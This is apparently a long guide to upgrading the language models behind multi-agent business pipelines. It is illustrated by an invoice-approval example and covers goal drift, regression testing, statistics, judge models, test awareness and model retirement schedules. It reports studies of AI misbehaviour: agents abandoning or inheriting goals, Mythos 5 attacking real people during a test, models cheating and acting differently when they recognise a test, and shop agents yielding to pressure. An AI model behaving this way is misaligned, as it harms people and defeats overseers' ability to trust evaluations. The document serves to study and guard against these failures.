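An operator may want to change the rules and the model at the same time. Menon and colleagues tested part of this by changing the goal but not the model. After a model had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, they changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change. They counted the model as having switched if its drift from the profit goal averaged above 0.8 over the next ten steps.

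The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched, and in one run it concluded that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate". It had in fact followed its original instructions, which the edited prompt no longer showed.

Menon and colleagues expected that agents might be especially likely to stick to their own earlier messages. The experiment can't show this, because no model read another model's history. It does show that an agent can follow a record of older behavior over an edited prompt, even when the old behavior was correct at the time.

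If the invoice company lowered its limit from €10,000 to €5,000 during the upgrade, the record would contain many €7,000 invoices that the old agent had properly released. The new agent might keep releasing such invoices, or it might report the old approvals as violations. Including the previous limit and the date of the change in the prompt would at least explain why the old approvals exceed the new limit.

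A short test of which instruction a model follows doesn't predict these results well, so it can't replace a long test on inherited history. In another experiment, the system prompt set the profit goal and the next user message told the agent to minimize emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, and Qwen followed it the next most often. But Qwen was among the worst models in the takeovers, while the Gemini models, which mostly obeyed the user here, had no trouble following the edited goal.

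### Weaker effects in an emergency room

Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent orders the queue of patients. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients first, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity push it to put the sickest first. Drift is the fraction of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient is ahead. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in the queue and the other is last, the uninsured patient is ahead in two of the four pairs, so drift is 0.5.

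Inherited drift was much weaker here. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen still showed notable drift. In the takeover with a temporary goal, only Qwen and the standard version of Gemini failed to recover fully. These experiments used five seeds instead of ten, and individual runs were more erratic.

Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and that shorter runs or the models' own values may also matter. Another likely reason is that an old mistake in the queue disappears once a doctor sees the patient, while a wrong stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

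The values also make the scores harder to interpret. A model that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front gets a worse score, though many people would prefer that behavior. The invoice company would probably see a mix of the two patterns, because most invoices leave the queue within days, but a fraudulent supplier stays on the approved list until someone removes it.

### A lost goal or an inherited mistake

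A model swap can lose a goal that the old agent pursued, or preserve a mistake that the old agent had made. Consider again an old approving agent that had begun to release invoices without a delivery record, against its instructions. The company could run the new agent on such invoices with and without the old history:

| With an empty history | With the old history | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
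| Holds them | Holds them | The new agent follows the goal despite the old record |
| Holds them | Releases them | The new agent has taken over the old mistake |
| Releases them | Releases them | The new agent doesn't follow the goal under these instructions |

Comparing the old and new agents' decisions would miss the mistake in the second row. Both agents release the invoices, so there is no behavioral drift, but the pipeline still isn't pursuing its assigned goal. In the first row the decisions differ, and the new agent's decision is better.

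The two failures also need different repairs. If the new agent has picked up a mistake from the history, the company can correct or summarize the history. If the agent makes the mistake even with an empty history, the company has to change the instructions or the model. A good history can hide this second failure, as GPT-4o mini's better results with Sonnet's history suggest. In that case, removing the history would make the agent perform worse.

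A third possibility in a pipeline is that an agent follows its role so strictly that it harms the overall goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts this as goal drift and gives the example of a verifying agent that accepts only answers beyond doubt. A new checking agent that was equally strict could reject every invoice with a one-cent discrepancy, which would follow its instructions but make the company pay its suppliers late.

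### Tests of newer models

Menon and colleagues ran their experiments between December 2025 and February 2026, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5.1. No one appears to have published the same takeover test on the models that operators would upgrade to in late 2026. An operator can't infer from GPT-5.1's resilience how GPT-6.2 will behave, and the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to Fable 5.2. Arike and colleagues had advised against using their original version of the test to compare future models, because it was too easy for the best ones.

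Related tests suggest that the general problem persists. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) examines agents that resume a task and no longer apply a safety constraint from earlier in the conversation. It tested seven models on 412 cases from six areas of tool use and found this failure in all of them, with a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. Restoring the constraints and checking each action before execution eliminated the observed failures for that model. Each test used the same model throughout, so these failures can occur without an upgrade.

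The content of a limit can matter too. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models whose instructions conflicted with other values. The agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but rarely drifted from those two values. Violations also tended to become more frequent over time. An agent might therefore be less likely to follow an instruction to send complete supplier files, including bank details, to an outside auditor than to follow the €10,000 rule.

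How well a developer's models keep to a goal can also change a lot from one generation to the next. In the trading test by Menon and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini strayed from the profit goal under pressure, while the later GPT-5-mini kept to it both on its own and after taking over from the run that had strayed.

### Long-running agents whose model changed

Records of real deployments cover longer periods and more varied situations than these tests. But operators rarely change only the model, so the records can't show how much of any difference in behavior came from the swap.

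Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its first system prompt, which software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, gave it the task of generating profits. Claudius lost money while running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, partly because staff talked it into selling at a loss. In the second phase, it ran on Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

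Anthropic had also rewritten the instructions, given Claudius a customer database and a web browser, and shown it how much it had paid for each item. The company opened shops in other cities and added two agents, one as chief executive and one to make merchandise. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering, which an operator could have done without a new model.

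The chief executive agent shows how misleading a single measure of the goal can be. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Someone tracking only discounts would have thought the shop had become much stricter. The executive ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

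The eagerness to please lasted through both model changes. Claudius and the executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful causes much of this behavior. If so, an upgrade within the same model family may preserve a fault along with the goal, even when the new model doesn't read the old one's history.

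The AI Village is a larger public experiment in which agents with their own computers work on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews 19 models and 16 goals from April to December of that year. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 often abandoned their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. GPT-5.2 had not done this by the time of the review, but it had also joined recently, since its predecessor GPT-5.1 joined only in November, according to the timeline by AI Digest, which runs the Village.

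Other conditions changed over those months. The organizers set new goals every one to four weeks, closed the chat to outside visitors, and raised the running time from two hours a day to four. Each model also ran as a single copy with its own memory, so, as Tekofsky points out, it is impossible to separate the model's tendencies from the effects of what that copy remembered. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to treat its own misclicks as further interface faults, which a fresh copy might not have done.

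The Village was still running in December 2026, and goals could still shift there. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8*, an agent on that model narrowed a goal meant for all the agents to just one of them, and noticed only afterward.

In some projects the change of model is easy to miss. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes four stations that started with the same prompt and budget but turned out very differently. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), published in May by Andon Labs, the company that set up the stations, names Claude Opus 4.7 as the model behind one of them. That model was new in April, so an earlier one must have run the station for most of the six months.

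Individual users have reported smaller swaps. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, went through five configurations of coding agents in three weeks without changing the project's architecture. Two used the same model with different context lengths. Meiklejohn credits the unchanged part of the system with holding the project together, but also found that some new models were worse at something the old ones had done well.

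Stark (2026), in *Which Molty?*, secretly changed the model behind a research assistant four times in four weeks but kept its memory. The other user never noticed, and Stark concludes that memory matters more than the model. This is weak evidence because the test relied on one user and didn't compare the models' decisions. The invoice company's staff might not notice for months that an agent had started releasing payments it used to hold.

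## Testing a new model before the switch

Before the upgrade, the invoice company can check for such a change by running both models on the same invoices and comparing what they do. For this it needs a regression suite, a stored set of cases that an operator runs on both versions to find behavior the new one has lost.

### Building the suite

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed test suite that covers an organization's core work and its earlier failures. The operator reruns it whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. The invoice company has both kinds of case in its archive. Each correction in its prompts also reflects a mistake some model once made, so each should get a test case. A staff member has to decide the right action for every invoice in the suite, because the old agent's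 decision may have been wrong.

Tests of single agents would have missed the €10,090 payment, since each agent did its own job acceptably. The suite therefore needs four kinds of cases:

| Cases | What runs | Example | What the company scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The reading agent, on a stored scan | Supplier 212's invoice with separate freight | Whether goods, freight and total are in the right fields |
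| One handoff | The reading and checking agents | The same invoice | Whether the checking agent finds the 2.4% difference |
| Whole pipeline | All four agents, with a copy of the payment tool that sends no money | The same invoice | Whether a person sees it before it enters the queue |
| Rule under pressure | The approving agent, with its usual tools and history | A €12,000 invoice due today and a manager's email asking for its release | Whether the agent releases it |

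The company can multiply its single-agent cases by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the date format or the tilt of the scan. Nobody has to label these variants, because the right decision is the same as for the original invoice. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tests small text classifiers this way. Its tool makes a small edit to an input, such as adding spaces, and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. It compares two versions of a classifier only on inputs that both classify correctly before the edit. After one retraining, accuracy on the original inputs rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

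Handoff cases need fresh messages from the new model, so the company can't rely on old recordings alone. *Chronicle* (2026) describes cut-point replay, which reruns chosen steps of a recorded failure and takes the rest from the recording. It also checks that the code calls each recorded step the expected number of times. When every step came from the recording, the method reproduced six failures identically in 20 repetitions, but a full replay can't test a new model because no model runs. To test a new reading agent, the company would run that agent and everything after it live, and take only the purchase order and delivery record from the recording. This works as long as the new agent looks up the same order. If it misreads the order number, the recorded response no longer fits the request, and the test should stop there and report a failure.

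The cases with pressure should include harmless ones, such as an urgent €2,000 invoice with complete papers. Otherwise, an agent that holds everything would get a perfect score. Some of the pressure should come late in a long run. The company should also test the €10,000 rule wherever its agents read it, because Gemma did so badly with rules in documents.

### Scoring actions

For each case, the company should score what the agent did with its tools and ignore what it wrote about its intentions. The earlier experiments on stated commitment suggest this, as does a more serious security incident from July 2026. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently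 attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends checking an agent's trace, the record of its steps, for the right action. A short program can do this without interpreting the agent's wording. For the €12,000 invoice, it only has to check whether the agent called the release tool before a person approved the payment.

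Programs can also check the format of each message. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models on small programming tasks with fixed output requirements. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change could stop the next agent from reading a message. Output for the SQL and authentication tasks stayed stable, while output for tasks with structured data changed more, though the comparison was small and manual.

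Not every failed case should block an upgrade. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong over the updates they studied. Even when an update raised accuracy, it broke at least one correct prediction 87.9% of the time. They recommend grouping similar cases into slices and failing a slice only if its score falls by more than a set amount. The invoice company could use slices for foreign currencies, missing delivery records and handwritten corrections. The €10,000 rule needs a stricter standard, because the company doesn't want to accept even one unapproved payment, however much the rest of the slice improves.

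Slices also help when the company can't run every test. *CASPER* (2026) uses an agent's execution logs to estimate which slices a change will affect, and runs those first. It found affected slices more reliably than a random order did, across different kinds of changes and test budgets. This approach may save less testing when a model swap affects all four agents at once.

### Changing one thing at a time

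OpenAI's migration guide for GPT-5.6 gives an order for the comparison. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the invoice company would read the results:

| Model | Prompt | Settings | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 94% |
| New | Old | Same reasoning effort | 90% |
| New | Old | One level less reasoning | 89% |
| New | Old, with the smallest fix for a measured failure | Same reasoning effort | 95% |
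| New | The same fixed prompt | One optional new feature added | 95% |

Only the model differs between the top two rows, so if the 4-point drop is larger than the variation between reruns, it comes from how the new model responds to the old prompt. The fix adds 5 points with the model held constant. A company that changed the model, prompt and reasoning effort together would see only a rise from 94% to 95%. It wouldn't learn that the new model depends on the added sentence, and someone might delete that sentence a month later to shorten the prompt.

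To keep the settings the same, the company has to preserve the reasoning effort that the old model actually used, even if that was a default its code didn't set. It should also record the model name returned with each response, so that it doesn't accidentally measure an alias or a fallback. The company also needs to run the old setup a second time, a step OpenAI's order doesn't include, to tell whether a 4-point difference is more than chance.

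OpenAI recommends measuring the agent's choice of tools, retries, timeouts and cost per successful task, as well as whether its answers are correct. Two versions can make the same decisions even though one looks up every order three times. OpenAI also warns against making a failing test pass by loosening the required format or removing a required behavior. In a pipeline, a team might be tempted to let the checking agent accept messages without a freight field because the new reading agent often leaves it out.

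Once the new model passes, the company can test the old corrections by removing them one at a time. *DarwinX* (2026), which evolves scaffolds automatically, notes that an edit becomes unnecessary when a new model does the same thing without it. It recommends rescoring the existing edits instead of starting over.

Liu and colleagues also propose running the old and repaired scaffolds on both models to find out whether a repair is specific to the new model. If the repair adds 5 points on both models, it fixed a general weakness that the company could have fixed without an upgrade. If it adds 5 points on only the new model, it compensates for something particular to that model.

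Testing one change at a time can miss changes that work only together, like the new reading and checking agents in the earlier example. When a change does badly on its own and the company understands why, the company should also test it with the other change it seems to need.

### Agreeing beforehand on what must hold

The suite produces a list of differences, and the company still has to decide which of them matter. Liu and colleagues propose an acceptance contract, a written set of conditions that the operator fixes before anyone starts to adapt the new agent. It contains mandatory tests, complete paths that must work with the real systems, rules without exceptions, minimum quality levels, the users it applies to and limits on cost. It also assigns each requirement of the old agent, and each new one, to one of four groups. For the invoice company, they might look like this:

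| Decision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Preserve | A person sees every invoice above €10,000 |
| Transform | The single "amount" becomes separate fields for goods, freight and total, and the €10,000 rule applies to the total |
| Add | The checking agent compares the bank account with the supplier's last three invoices |
| Retire | The approving agent writes a paragraph of reasons for every routine approval |

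The freight problem shows why "transform" should be a separate group. If the company only asked the new agent to preserve the old output, it would reject the agent's better reading of the invoice, but if it accepted any improvement, it would let the €10,090 payment through. A transformation needs an approved conversion that keeps the meaning, which here is the sentence about the total. Someone also needs to approve retiring a requirement, so that an obligation isn't treated as obsolete just because the new agent dropped it.

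Each test then ends in one of four results: pass, fail, unknown or not run. If the order lookup times out, the test counts as not run. If the delivery record contradicts itself and the checker can't determine the right decision, the result is unknown. Neither counts as a pass, and the company can't approve the upgrade while a mandatory requirement has either result.

Recording interrupted attempts as "not run" rather than as failures can change a score substantially. In one web-shopping test that Liu and colleagues audited, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, and 27 of the remaining 39 passed a check of the web addresses the agent returned. The agent's success rate was therefore 16% of all attempts, or 69% of those that weren't interrupted. Someone who compared the 16% with an uninterrupted run of another model would mistake the effect of the quota for a difference between the models.

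An agent that declines a doubtful case can pass the safety requirement without completing the job. The company should record both results, because otherwise a new approving agent could look very reliable just by sending most invoices to a person.

Liu and colleagues present all of this as a proposal. They have audited existing test records but have not yet run controlled experiments to test whether contracts improve deployments. Their audits show that a simple check can miss a requirement. In a synthetic financial report, five of 60 records had acceptable numbers but broke the report's other requirements, though three of the five violations involved disputed date rules.

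### Whether gains can make up for losses

A new model will usually fix some cases and break others, so the company needs a rule for weighing them. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, use such a rule to decide whether to keep an edit to an agent's scaffold. In its simplest form, they keep the edit if:

average score after − average score before > loss

The loss is the total score lost on tasks that got worse, divided by the number of tasks in the whole set. The left side already subtracts the losses once, so the gains must be more than twice the losses.

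In the earlier example of 1,000 past invoices, the new approving agent fixed 70 decisions and broke 40. Its net gain was 3 points and its loss was 4, so this rule would reject it. But about 25 of the changes in each direction were rerun variation. Without them, the agent fixed about 45 decisions and broke about 15. The net gain is still 3 points, but the loss falls to about 1.5, so the rule would accept it. Zhang and colleagues can set a minimum drop below which a task doesn't count as worse. A single invoice decision is either right or wrong, so the invoice company would do better to run each invoice several times and compare the averages.

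They tested the rule on 236 office tasks in five areas, such as calendars and human resources. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the results and wrote the edits. These are the average accuracies across the five areas:

| Scaffold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.81% |
| With edits that passed the rule | 66.46% |
| With the best candidate edit kept every time | 56.11% |

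Keeping every edit made three of the five areas worse. With the rule, none got worse, but the average gain was only 0.65 points. On these tasks, the rule helped mainly by rejecting bad edits, and it accepted a change at only four of 16 stages.

The rule also depended on an analysis that GUARD runs before proposing an edit. The analysis separates requirements that the last edit broke from those the agent has never met, and protects those it already meets. When Zhang and colleagues removed this analysis but kept the rule, accuracy fell to 59.13%. The edits passed on the tasks used to select them but failed on new ones. The same could happen to a company that keeps editing its prompts until its own test suite passes.

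A strict rule can still allow large gains. *Self-Harness* (2026) also checks each edit for regressions, and its final scaffolds improved results on both the tuning tasks and the held-back tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on the AppWorld benchmark, from 44.4% to 85.0%.

All these experiments changed the scaffold around a fixed model, so they don't show how well the rule would work for model swaps. The rule also lets enough gains offset any loss. The invoice company shouldn't accept five unapproved payments above €10,000 in return for eleven better readings of handwriting. It could reject any upgrade that breaks a requirement with no exceptions, and weigh gains against losses only for the remaining cases. Hossain and colleagues' tool similarly separates regressions that block a release from those that only produce a warning. Liu and colleagues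 suggest comparing the two approaches on the same set of edits but have not done so.

### How many cases a rare failure takes

Suppose the new approving agent gets 300 test cases right without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If a new model handles about 300 test cases without a failure, the test rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 invoices a month, the model could still make about 100 wrong decisions a month. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, provided none fail, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

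A random sample gives a looser limit on the failure rate for rare kinds of invoices. If 2% of the company's invoices exceed €10,000, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Six correct decisions would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on these invoices. The company needs 300 invoices above €10,000, about six weeks' worth, to get the 1% limit for the rule it cares about most.

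The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the invoices that will arrive later. Running 100 invoices three times each doesn't provide 300 independent cases, because an agent that processes an invoice correctly once will probably do so again. A suite full of past incidents is good for finding known problems, but it isn't a random sample, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work. The company should keep a separate random sample for that.

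Repeated runs help show whether a particular case has become less reliable. *AgentAssay* (2026) replaces a single pass-or-fail result with a statistical verdict based on several runs. It describes another tool that uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the failures between two versions so unevenly. If the old agent succeeds in ten runs out of ten and the new one in seven, all three failures would fall on the new agent by chance about one time in ten. With five failures, the figure is 1.6%. In a suite of several hundred cases, a few drops that large may still be due to chance, so the company should rerun those cases before looking for a cause.

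The sample also stops being a fair test once the company uses it to repair the agent. A prompt edited to fix six failures will probably pass those six cases whether or not it helps with others. Liu and colleagues therefore require fresh cases for the final decision if earlier results influenced the design. The invoice company can set aside a month of invoices that nobody looks at until the prompts are finished. If the agent fails on them and someone edits the prompt again, the next decision needs another month's invoices.

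### When the judge changes too

A program can check an amount or a tool call, but not whether a message to a supplier explains clearly why a payment is on hold. Companies often have a language model judge such text. They may upgrade that model too, and the new version can reverse many of the old one's judgments, as the relevance grades showed.

Suppose the old judge approved 90% of the old agent's messages. The company upgrades both the agent and the judge, and the new judge approves 93% of the new agent's messages. The new judge also approves 95% of the old agent's stored messages. By the new judge's standard, the messages got slightly worse, even though the reported approval rate rose from 90% to 93%.

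The company has to store the old outputs as well as the old scores, so that the new judge can score the outputs of both versions. Liu and colleagues give each checker a version number because changing a checker can change the scores. In one record they audited, correcting the checker raised the number of passes among 19 old outputs from 10 to 12. The success rate rose from 53% to 63%, although the agent's work had not changed.

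Scoring both versions with the same judge makes the comparison fair, but the judge can still be wrong about both. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the judge on outputs that experts have already assessed, including some with planted errors, and counting false approvals separately from false rejections. A second judge from another developer can expose some mistakes, though it may make some of the same ones. The invoice company also shouldn't use the judge to decide anything that a program or an employee can check directly.

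### When the model recognizes the test

A test predicts a model's later behavior only if the model treats the test like real work, and recent models often detect the difference. A model that expects to be tested may hold an invoice that it would release in production.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for such effects in its Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema points out that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

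An upgrade can change how much a model reacts to a test. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), two models worked in an environment built to tempt them into cheating. One version of the prompt included a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior:

| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
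| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The upgrade reduces cheating by 23 points without the sentence and by 46 points with it, so an operator whose test was easy to recognize would have thought the upgrade twice as effective. The post describes its results as very tentative, and this comparison covers a single, rather obvious environment.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose improved the results substantially, while giving it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. An agent that approves invoices might release a €12,000 invoice it should hold because it treats the test as a measure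 of speed, or hold a harmless one because it treats the test as a measure of caution.

The invoice company's ordinary cases are probably the hardest for a model to recognize as tests, since a stored invoice looks just like a new one. Cases that pressure the agent to break a rule are easier to recognize. An invented supplier, an empty notes file and a manager who demands a violation in the first message would make a model suspicious. To make such a case more realistic, the company can put it among forty ordinary invoices, use a real supplier's papers and keep the usual history and tools. It can also compare the agent's decisions in the test suite with those on similar invoices in its records, and later confirm them in a limited trial on live work.

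The company could measure how much recognizing a test affects results on its own suite by running the cases with pressure twice on each model, the second time with an added sentence saying that the case is a test. If the sentence changes the new model's decisions much more than the old one's, the difference between their test scores is a poor guide to how they will differ in deployment.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. If the approving agent releases the €12,000 invoice on the grounds that the supplier is obviously fictional, the company should record a failure.

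## Version pinning, staged rollout and rollback

After the new model passes its tests, the invoice company needs both models available for weeks or months so that it can move live work over gradually. It can keep using the old model by pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" instead of an alias such as "gpt-5".

### What a snapshot leaves open

Pinning a snapshot keeps the model the same but not the software that runs it. The image fault that OpenAI repaired in September 2026 changed how two models handled pictures, and neither model's name changed. A reading agent pinned to one of them could have changed behavior twice, when the fault appeared and when OpenAI repaired it.

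The interface can change too. Anthropic warns that a new version of its API can remove a setting for every model, including old ones, so the company has to pin the API version as well. Tools run by the provider can also change. On September 17, 2026, Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and edits files. The new version's built-in tools had different names, and it edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Anyone whose code read those tool calls had 18 days to adapt before the old version shut down.

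Some operators also keep their prompts or tests with the provider. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts, its Agent Builder and its Evals service for shutdown on November 30, 2026. A company that kept its regression tests in Evals had to move them elsewhere, even if it had pinned its model.

The company's own data also changes every day, because suppliers send new documents and the agents add to the notes file. To separate the effects of these changes from those of changes by the provider, the company could rerun a few dozen fixed cases on the pinned model each morning, using fixed copies of the notes and purchase orders. If the results shift by more than they normally vary between reruns, the cause is probably a change on the provider's side.

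### How long a snapshot lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. These are some of the retirements around the end of 2026:

| Model | Notice | End | What a later request gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | Rejection |
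| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | Rejection |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | Error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | An answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | An answer from Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | An answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash |

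OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4.1's shutdown, less than the six months its policy sets for generally available models. It sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown.

An alias may stop working when its snapshot does. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after its dated version shuts down. It won't, because OpenAI is shutting both down on the same day. The thread also quotes GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but by November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that started early could therefore have spent months testing a replacement that was no longer the recommended one.

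A fine-tuned model becomes unavailable when its base model is retired. If the invoice company had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to read its scans, it would lose that version on January 14, 2027. It also couldn't train a new one through OpenAI's self-service platform after January 6.

Anthropic gives shorter notice but publishes, far in advance, the earliest date it might retire a model. It won't retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, a year after its release. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and part of Google Cloud set their own dates.

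### When the name stays and the model changes

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and has since retired it. Since October 8, the Gemini API has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had pinned 3.7 Flash in its code kept getting answers under that name, but they came from 3.8 Flash. The release notes announced the retirement and the rerouting on the same day.

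Google gave longer notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its messages were inconsistent. On September 18, it wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On November 2, it announced that requests for 2.5 Pro would go to 3.8 Flash from December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google warned of breaking changes, including new checks on function calls and the removal of settings that older code might still send.

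A model swap can cause problems even if it breaks no code. Gemini 4 Carbon accepts the same requests as Gemini 4 Argon, which it replaces, but it can use more tokens for thinking. Google advises customers to review their output limits and timeouts. An approving agent with a tight time limit could start exceeding it on December 15 even if no one has changed the pipeline.

On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's documentation. Rerouting requests to another model lets the pipeline keep processing invoices, while an error stops it and gets someone's attention. The error is usually safer for a pipeline that makes payments. If the provider returns a model name with each response, the company can produce the same effect by stopping the pipeline when that name differs from the one it tested.

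Microsoft has also moved customers automatically. Its Power Platform lets companies build apps and workflows with little code, including workflows with prompts that run on a chosen model. TrustList's *Power Platform prompts move to newer GPT models by 2 December* reports that Microsoft was moving many of these prompts to three replacement models by December 2, 2026. The affected prompts ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, or xAI's Grok 4.1. Prices per tier stay the same, but answers and token use may change.

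Anthropic still lists Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as active and won't retire either before February 2027. An operator who reaches a model through another company's platform also has to watch that company's retirement schedule.

Microsoft replaced o1 with o3 in Power Platform prompts in July 2025, and o3 with GPT-5 reasoning that December. A prompt that followed every replacement would have reached its fourth model by December 2026, even if nobody had edited it. Microsoft also upgrades its default model periodically and uses it as a fallback when an agent's chosen model is unavailable.

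Customers may get a short time to prepare for a new model or go back to the old one. When Microsoft moved agents in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, it offered a month of testing and one 30-day deferral, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also lets Copilot Studio customers keep a retired model for 30 days after an automatic upgrade.

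### Keeping a model on the company's own machines

A company can keep an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 31B for as long as it likes, because it has the model's files. To keep the model's behavior the same, it also has to preserve the serving software, the numerical precision and the template that turns messages into model input. It needs hardware to run all of this and someone to maintain it. Renting the model from a hosting company is easier, but the host can drop the model or change the serving software.

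Keeping an old model also has drawbacks no matter who runs it. The pipeline keeps making the old model's mistakes, while competitors may get better work for less money. The company also keeps adding corrections for that one model to its prompts and tools, so an eventual move may need more repairs. It does avoid testing every version in between. For invoices, keeping the same model for a year or two could be sensible, provided the company tests possible successors before it needs one.

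### Running the new pipeline in the shadow

A shadow run sends copies of live invoices through the new pipeline while the old one still makes the real decisions. The new pipeline mustn't affect anything outside the shadow run, so its payment tool records transfers without sending them, its emails are not delivered, and its agents write to a copy of the notes file. Reading can have effects too, for example if opening an invoice in the accounting system marks it as processed.

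If the company refreshes the copied notes from the live file every night, it never sees how the new agents cope with their own notes. If it doesn't, the two files grow apart, and later differences may come from the notes rather than from the day's invoice. Running one shadow of each kind would separate the two effects, at extra cost.

A shadow run also can't complete a case that depends on a reply. If the new checking agent asks a supplier for a missing delivery record, the supplier never receives the question, so the test can show that the agent asked but not what it would have done with the answer.

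Its great advantage is that both versions decide the same invoices. Where they make the same decision, it is right or wrong for both, so staff only have to judge the disagreements. Suppose the old version is right on 95% of invoices and the new one on 93%, because the new one breaks 4% and fixes 2%. Let d be the share of invoices on which only one version is right (0.06), and δ the difference in success (0.02). The number of invoices needed is roughly:

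n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ² ≈ 1,200

The factor 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two versions are equally good. The factor 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect the difference in four out of five attempts. At 10,000 invoices a month, collecting 1,200 takes less than four days. Running the old version as a second shadow would show how many of the disagreements come from rerun variation.

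### How many invoices a canary release takes

In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real work. Now payments go out and suppliers answer, but each invoice goes through only one version. Separate groups of invoices make a less precise comparison. With p₁ = 0.95 for the old version and p₂ = 0.93 for the new one, the number needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

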